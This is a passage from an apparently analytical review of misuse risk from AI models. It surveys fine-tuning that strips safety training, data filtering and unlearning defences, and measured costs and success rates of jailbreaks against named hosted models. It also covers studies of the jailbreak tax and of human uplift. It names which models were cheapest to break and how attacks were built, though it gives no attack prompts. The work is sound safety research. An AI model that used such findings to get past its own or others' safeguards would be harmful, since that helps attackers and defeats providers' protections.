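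Murphy and colleagues conclude that a risk assessment should treat refusal as illusory and assume that a fine-tunable model will help with any request to the best of its ability. This strict view fairly described the services they tested. But they also point out that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks, although more sophisticated attackers might evade one. Their results therefore show that refusals and data screening were not enough, but not that a provider with working answer filters, or one that sells no fine-tuning, is equally vulnerable.

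The experiments date from February 2025, and providers may well check more now. The original model's safety scores are weak evidence about a fine-tuned copy, so a company that buys fine-tuning should ask whether the provider's answer filters and monitoring cover customised models.

### Harmless fine-tuning and unreliable graders

Customers can weaken safety training without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary sets of instructions and answers and found that safety fell, though less than after a deliberate attack. They suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier safety training as it learns new material, or that training that rewards helpfulness may conflict with training that rewards caution. They imagine a school that adapts a chatbot for its pupils, assumes the original safeguards still work, and never tests them.

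Dombrowski and colleagues trained models on up to 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, some of them refusals. Llama-3.1-405B's compliance with dangerous biology requests still rose from 3% to 77%.

Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, tested how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, five times each with different random seeds. Harmfulness rose in every case, but by varying amounts. One model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed. Safety fell much less when the researchers trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, so the new material, rather than the fine-tuning process itself, seems to cause most of the damage.

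Three of the same researchers helped write *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), which objects to this whole line of work. The team fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some of the datasets called for answers of a single letter or word, and models trained on these often answered the safety questions in the same way. A single letter is no help to someone asking for criminal advice, but Llama Guard, an AI safety grader from Meta, judged many of these replies unsafe. It therefore counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 27% to 49%.

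After training on school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. The Qwen model that had seemed to get worse after science training improved after mathematics training, from 27% harmful answers to 8%. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore make a model safer or less safe.

This objection most weakens studies of harmless fine-tuning, especially where the new task calls for very short answers. It probably doesn't explain the 405-billion-parameter Llama's jump to 77%, since that model still scored 0.89 on written answers to trivia questions. It weakens the evidence on deliberate attacks even less. *TamperBench* excluded badly damaged models and its grader rewarded specific answers, and the agents that Siu and colleagues tested had to complete tasks, which an incoherent model could hardly do. But a high score can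 still mislead in studies of deliberate attacks. Murphy and colleagues produced one model with a harmfulness score above 93%, but when they read its answers, they found that the quality had dropped badly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring coherence alongside safety. For a company with one fine-tuned model to check, reading a sample of its answers would provide much of the same information.

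### Taking the knowledge out

If the knowledge left in the weights is the problem, developers could try to remove it after pretraining with unlearning methods. Tampering is a good way to test whether these methods have worked. A model that has really lost some knowledge should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it. If the model recovers the knowledge after a little training, the knowledge was probably only hidden.

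Che, Casper and colleagues used tampering as a test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Che and colleagues' study found circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, more resistant to tampering than rival methods. But across that study and others like it, hostile training undid existing defences in several hundred steps or fewer.

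O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by filtering related material out of the training text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

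They then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. This is the strongest evidence that a developer can do something lasting to protect an open-weight model.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data also changes what "the base model's risk profile" means. Safety training adds refusals to a base model that has already learned this material, so removing the refusals exposes it. Filtering produces a different base model, which has much less to expose. Even someone who gives safety training no credit should therefore count effective filtering as lowering the risk, and test whether it worked.

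A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. Their models were also small and had no formal instruction training, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the biology benchmark. The 300 million tokens of further training were about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, and a well-funded attacker with enough good data could use far more. Filtering therefore seems to make the knowledge harder to regain, but not impossible.

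Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Casper and colleagues find it most promising for whole fields of science or engineering. It has done little to lastingly change simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to refuse, or to remove knowledge of narrow scientific topics. They consider OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data ineffective. Filtering may be even harder for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the tenfold gain from filtering, but says a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must still include malicious fine-tuning.

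*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three models against attacks that involve no retraining and so take less effort. The models included SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and a small Llama model with a safeguard designed to make it self-destruct under hostile training. Harmful answers increased substantially. The tests did not include O'Brien and colleagues' models, which matters because a trick that gets past a refusal cannot bring out knowledge that the model never acquired. The result is therefore evidence against relying on pretraining that mainly shapes behaviour, but much weaker evidence against removing a whole subject from the training data.

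Newer work combines filtering with active suppression. During pretraining on filtered text, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed medical knowledge at intervals, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed further training on medical papers to predict them as well as an unfiltered model could, and it needed more than 20 times as much of this training as a model with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also removed some of the model's other knowledge, though this trade-off improved as models grew. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted medical text, so it is still unclear how much harder the method would make it to get practical help with a dangerous task.

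## How hard is it to bypass the safeguards of a hosted model?

A provider that keeps its weights secret and doesn't offer fine-tuning blocks the easiest attacks. Unless someone steals the weights, an attacker has to find a jailbreak that gets past the model's safety training, the classifiers around it and any monitoring by the provider. Testers measure how hard this is in hours, dollars or attempts. Their results range from success in about ten minutes to failure after more than a thousand hours.

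Every model can be jailbroken, but for some models a working jailbreak is very hard to find. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why a jailbreak always exists. Developers train a safeguard on examples to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. No set of examples defines that boundary perfectly, so the safeguard will always classify some harmful requests as harmless. But a developer can make those requests very hard to find. Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools.

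How well the strict view fits a hosted model depends on how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to reach a version that doesn't refuse. If it takes an evening and $50, almost anyone who wants the unrestricted model can have it, and the strict view fits well. If it takes weeks of specialist work, far fewer people can get the same help, though a hostile government could still do it, and every failed attempt gives the provider a chance to notice and close the account. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it without repeating that work until the provider blocks it, so making jailbreaks hard to find protects people only if the provider also blocks published ones quickly.

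### What expert attackers have managed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a team that looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 the team had been testing models for two years and had bypassed the safeguards of every one it tried. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this had begun to take much longer. One model took about ten minutes to break, using an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The attackers also became more skilled over this period, so even an unchanged time would have indicated stronger defences.

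The improvement was uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content. Times for different providers' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains to companies' targeted work on a few dangers, including added classifiers, rather than to more capable models. In a public attack contest that the institute helped run, models' scores on a capability test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak, or that a model with strong biology safeguards is strong elsewhere.

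In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak for its defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. CNAS describes this as a first for the company, though testers did find narrower jailbreaks. The figures average nearly two attempts a minute, which suggests that a typical attempt was short.

Three months later, the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute could not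 verify how well the final version worked.

These two results are compatible, because they concern different companies' systems and a team that specialises in jailbreaks can do far more in an hour than an occasional contestant. The institute had also developed a stronger automated attack in February, which CNAS says made jailbreaks easier to find again. Developers have automated their searches too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI, to look for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, which is more than most attackers could spend.

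### The same attacks against four providers

The times experts take to bypass safeguards are hard to compare because the people, tasks and rules differ between tests. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to solve this by running the same attacks on several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

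The researchers built 1,500 attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers tried each attack on a few harmful requests and dropped the ones that did badly. They tested the rest on 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

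| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5. The strict view is nearly right for a model like that, at least in the areas where the attacks worked.

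The dollar figures are less solid than the ranking, which stayed the same whichever assumptions the researchers used. The average is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, but a real attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first that works. In the four areas other than biology, the estimate was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For biology, it was more than $14,200 for both. If the attacker skips the quick first check and tests every attack in full, Gemini's cost in the other four areas rises to between $1,900 and $6,200. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards as $24, while the one-at-a-time estimate is $206. All these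 figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

In the full results, the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so they don't support the announcement's further claim that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every area. Companies seem to have worked hardest on preventing biological misuse. The expert's attacks produced ten biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other areas.

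The grading may have made the biology safeguards look stronger than they were. An AI model graded whether each attack had worked, and when the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human judgements, they found that it had missed a third of the real successes in biology. If it missed that many in the main test, an attack that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, so passing was possible, but some working biology attacks probably went uncounted. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their count may be too low and argue that the errors don't change how the models compare.

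The strong results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are still notable because they come from FAR.AI. Adam Gleave, who runs it, has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade and was until recently pessimistic about stopping determined misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard.

FAR.AI found even weaker protection in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that its developer also hosts. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports attacks on the hosted version in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request when asked directly, but complied with 98% to 100% of them under each of three attacks. Two of the attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes of work. The third took about 15 minutes because someone had already published it for an earlier DeepSeek model and it still worked unchanged.

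An attacker can choose among all these products, and if Fable 5 refuses a request, Grok may not. Strong safeguards therefore do the most good on a model that can do something dangerous that more weakly protected models cannot. On a model without such a capability, they may mainly send attackers elsewhere, which lowers the provider's own risk but may do little to lower everyone else's.

### Success per attempt

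Other tests measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that organises public red-teaming contests, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which scores models on attacks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. In reports from November 2026, attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 1.4% of attempts for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The figures were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In a separate contest that month, success rates across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

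Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% at the 24th attempt. In practice, attempts are not independent, since an attacker may repeat the same mistake or lose the account.

One harmful answer is also rarely enough. Someone who needed 20 different answers and succeeded on 2.9% of attempts would need about 690 attempts, and the provider would see about 670 failures. With a universal jailbreak, the same person might need only a few more than 20 attempts. This is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, and why a per-attempt success rate cannot be converted into a cost like FAR.AI's.

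In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an AI model attacked Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from misinformation to malware. Fixed attacks, which do not react to the model's answers, succeeded less than 0.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The most effective attacks, which adapted to each refusal, succeeded for 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. FAR.AI's leaderboard used only fixed attacks, partly because adaptive ones cost much more to run at that scale. Its clean results for Fable 5 therefore don't cover the kind of attack that worked best in Franco's tests.

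Franco also found that a newer model can be easier to jailbreak. Across the two kinds of attack used on all three models, the success rate was 2.72% against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1. The rate for Fable 5.1 may be higher partly because Franco used a newer attacking model against it. Fable 5.1 was weakest mostly on subjects such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. On exploit development and ransomware, the success rate was near zero against both Fable models.

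*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The tests described so far define success quite differently.

| Test | What counts as a success | Who or what attacks |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, described by Davies | A reusable method that gets harmful, accurate help across many exchanges | Specialists, who adapt as they go |
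| Timm and colleagues | One fixed attack that works on at least 75% of 72 requests in an area | A program, or one expert choosing from the same components |
| Struppek and colleagues | A harmful request answered under a given attack | Researchers with up to 150 minutes per attack |
| Gray Swan | A break within one attempt | Attacks that draw on public contests |
| Franco | One answer that at least four of five AI judges call harmful | An AI model |

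### Did anyone find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5?

In June 2026 two accounts of Fable 5 seemed to conflict. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Two weeks later, CNAS wrote that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days.

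Both accounts draw on the same tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes the institute's summary of them. Within a few hours, the institute's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task with tools. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, and they were still working on this when Fable 5 launched. The institute warned that it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test in a short time, so its hours did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. The "few hours" for Fable 5 therefore can't be compared with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

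Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and its test tasks included long ones such as compromising a target system. Anthropic's statement was accurate by that definition, because the institute's jailbreak could not do this. CNAS uses a looser definition, which requires the same added text to work on many different requests. The institute's jailbreak may well have met that definition, at least for single questions. CNAS was right that a jailbreak existed, but its summary omits that the agent version worked only some of the time and failed on long tasks. A reader might not learn from Anthropic's statement that government testers had got answers about hacking in an afternoon.

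The rest of the system card's evidence suggests that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were strong but had limits. A public contest with cash rewards drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced no universal jailbreak. Two attacks worked, each on one of the simpler tasks. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. They also had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. A private contest on Fable 5 itself had only 2,000 submissions, none successful.

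Professional testers did a little better. Trajectory Labs, also working mostly on the Opus 4.8 stand-in, got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser and to complete several simpler tasks. The firm had developed its attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It then spent about five more days on another method without finding a universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware written and failed.

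Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days. In its June statement, it wrote that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that it aimed to make one very expensive and to catch attacks through monitoring.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however many earlier attempts failed, provided the answer is as harmful as the testers think. The provider may then fix the weakness, but until someone repeats the attack on the new version, outsiders have only the provider's word that the fix works. The institute's check on GPT-5.5 ended without such a retest.

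Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones, as FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 shows. Suppose a share p of all the attacks FAR.AI's program could assemble would work. The chance that 1,000 random picks all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. So 1,000 failures show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 0.3% of the attacks work. The program could assemble more than 100 million attacks, so 300,000 of them could still work. The leaderboard's figure of "more than $14,200" comes from the same kind of reasoning. It is the minimum cost for someone who searches at random with that program, and a person with a better idea might pay much less.

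Two older models did well on one test and badly on another. Timm and colleagues also tried their 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak for either. Yet the UK institute had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours that April, though OpenAI had changed them since. Anthropic's own automated attacker got Opus 4.8, with its default safeguards, to complete 57% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 5% for Fable 5. Unlike FAR.AI's fixed attacks, this attacker could start again after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so 57% overstates the danger, but the clean leaderboard result was still weak evidence that Opus 4.8's safeguards were hard to bypass.

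Test results for hosted models also go out of date, because the provider can change the safeguards at any time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next. A change can strengthen the safeguards, as when a provider blocks a newly published jailbreak, but a customer who relies on last quarter's test may be relying on safeguards the provider has since replaced.

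A failed attack therefore shows only that people with a certain level of skill, access and time did not break a particular version of the model. On the tested-credit view, that is enough to lower the estimated risk from attackers no better equipped than the testers. For Fable 5 in June 2026, those attackers included people using published jailbreaks and most amateurs, but not a specialist team with a week to work on it.

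## What does an attacker gain once the safeguards are off?

Getting past a model's safeguards doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The jailbreak may make the model's answers worse, and even a perfect answer may add little to what the attacker could find with a search engine. Anyone who holds the strict view assumes that a bypassed model works as well as one with no safeguards, and that a model with no safeguards would really help someone do harm. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

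### The jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the share of its ability that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 64.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when asked plainly. Under 28 different jailbreaks, it averaged 39.1%. It lost 25.5 of its 64.6 points, a tax of about 39%. The loss of real skill may be larger, because random guessing would score about 25%.

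*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy models lose when they are jailbroken. Few people can judge whether bomb instructions would work, so the researchers used subjects with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary biology and mathematics questions, attacked them with eight jailbreaks, and graded the answers. They excluded questions that the model still refused, so the measured loss reflects only the quality of the answers. Under the worst attack, one model lost 92% of its accuracy in mathematics.

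How often an attack got an answer was a poor predictor of how good the answer was. In one test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded arithmetic problems to involve weapons or drugs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse. Some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by up to 26%. Other attacks, including fine-tuning, barely reduced accuracy, so an attacker who has the weights can largely avoid this loss.

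Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as the smaller ones. If that were still true, deployers of strong models could expect many jailbroken answers to be poor.

Newer models lose much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would do the same.

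| Claude model | GPQA Diamond, asked plainly | GPQA Diamond, under jailbreaks | Average loss across the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Zhu and colleagues state the average loss for Haiku 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, and the other averages follow from their published scores. The losses behind the 7.7% average varied widely. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost nothing on questions about laboratory protocols, but its score on planning DNA cloning fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Across the models, jailbreaks tended to lower scores more on questions that needed long reasoning than on those that needed only recall.

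An attacker cares about the quality of the answer, though, not the percentage lost. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking beat an unimpeded Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

The two studies may disagree about model size partly because they used different attacks. Many of the jailbreaks in the newer study disguise the request, so a model must decode it before answering. Zhu and colleagues found that models that decoded the requests got more questions right, and that Opus 4.5 could decode some disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. The largest losses in the older study came from attacks in which another AI model rewrote the request. Even a more capable model may be unable to recover a question that the rewriting has garbled.

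The averages in the table also include many jailbreaks that would fail against a real product, because Anthropic's classifiers block them almost every time. The losses from attacks that get through matter most. One automated attack got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's score at maximum thinking by only 2%. Some of the other attacks that often got through lowered scores by about a third. So jailbreaking still degrades the model's performance for attackers who can't obtain the best methods, but hardly at all for those who can.

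Long tasks may be different. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology tasks that required tools and many steps. Under nine jailbreaks, its performance fell by an average of 40%, with a range of 2% to 76%. The researchers tried only one of many possible ways to adapt the attacks to these tasks, so a more skilled attacker might lose less performance. But the model often stopped disguising its work partway through, and a real monitoring system would probably have caught it.

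Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. A developer should assume that a jailbroken model keeps its abilities unless it has tested that model with that jailbreak on that type of task. The study covers only Claude models, and other companies' models might lose more. But Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbreaks ruined its models' answers, so it is easier to believe their finding that the best jailbreaks don't.

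### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. If instructions from a jailbroken model for growing a virus in cells are perfect, but no better than those in a free textbook, the model gives an attacker no uplift, even though the instructions are dangerous. Researchers therefore measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the other tools.

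Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether the people contribute anything. Missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain that would matter for safety, which in their example is fivefold. The ratio needs careful interpretation when success is rare, because going from one success in a thousand to five in a thousand is also a fivefold gain.

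### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory until then. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had 39 four-hour sessions.

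The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to them near the end. The models had no safety classifiers, but turning off classifiers alone doesn't make a model helpful-only.

The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That gives an uplift ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the group without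 AI to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other outcomes tended to favour the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added later, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). That makes a fivefold gain unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a modest gain quite likely.

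The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Better models and more practised users could overcome some of these problems, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

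### Other trials in biology and cybersecurity

Novices gained much more from AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems that ranged from virology questions to writing code, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and more than 17% with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. Several of these models were also in Hong and colleagues' trial, so the difference between the two results probably comes mostly from the type of work, since it is easier for a model to help someone answer a question than to help them handle cells.

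The models in this study had their normal safeguards, and 89.6% of the people using them gave no sign of difficulty with those safeguards. Some may have met refusals without mentioning it, but the safeguards clearly didn't prevent a large gain. AI had no measurable benefit on one virology task, where people scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task. A missing instruction and some refusals make the result less reliable, but it is what we would expect if much of the models' value came from finding and explaining published work.

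The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial closer to the case that worries holders of the strict view. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But the groups were very small, and acquiring a weapon takes much more than a written plan.

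Later models seem to help more with planning, though progress has not been steady. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using it in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found large gains in cybersecurity with a model that anyone could use. The researchers recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses, and paired them by experience. One person in each pair could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through a coding agent. The researchers chose this set-up partly because it rarely interrupted the work for safety reasons, so an attacker would have little to bypass.

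After eight hours, the people with AI averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they had found and proved, and the people without it averaged 27. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without. The AI working alone scored 76 but never got into the internal network. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone without AI, so the model helped ordinary performers more than it raised the best results.

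Studying experts may be more important than studying novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. Experts can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and a model that made many novices slightly more dangerous could still do a lot of harm.

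Hong, Zhang, Yu and Anthropic all compared people who had access to AI with people who didn't. None compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them, so their results don't show how much an attacker gains from the bypass itself. That gain is probably small for work that a model with safeguards already helps with, as in Zhang's and Yu's trials, and larger for openly harmful requests that it would refuse.

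### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The other tools available to an attacker now include other AI models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an open-weight release should count as risky only to the extent that it adds to the risk from existing technology. They call this added risk "marginal risk".

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing how much risk an open model adds. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and identifies the defences that would exist without them. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the release adds, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method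 to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added, although the marginal risk looked low in some cases.

The same reasoning applies to a jailbroken hosted model. An attacker who can download an equally capable model and remove its refusals for under $200 gains very little by jailbreaking the hosted one.

But each new model also changes the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose that ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous one. Each comparison shows a ratio of only 1.1, but together the releases raise the chance to about 2.6 times its original level. Two companies could also each justify a release by pointing to the other's last one. Wallace and colleagues raised this worry about gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made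 on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow, since people may fine-tune the model afterwards. It recommends setting triggers for repeating the assessment.

This kind of gradual change may be the most likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

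Both sides are right because they answer different questions. The marginal comparison measures what one deployer can change by holding back a model. A comparison with people who have no AI, like the internet group in Hong and colleagues' trial, measures how much all the releases together have changed the danger. A deployer that uses only the marginal comparison will tend to find every release acceptable, so deployers also need a fixed baseline.

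### Weak and strong models

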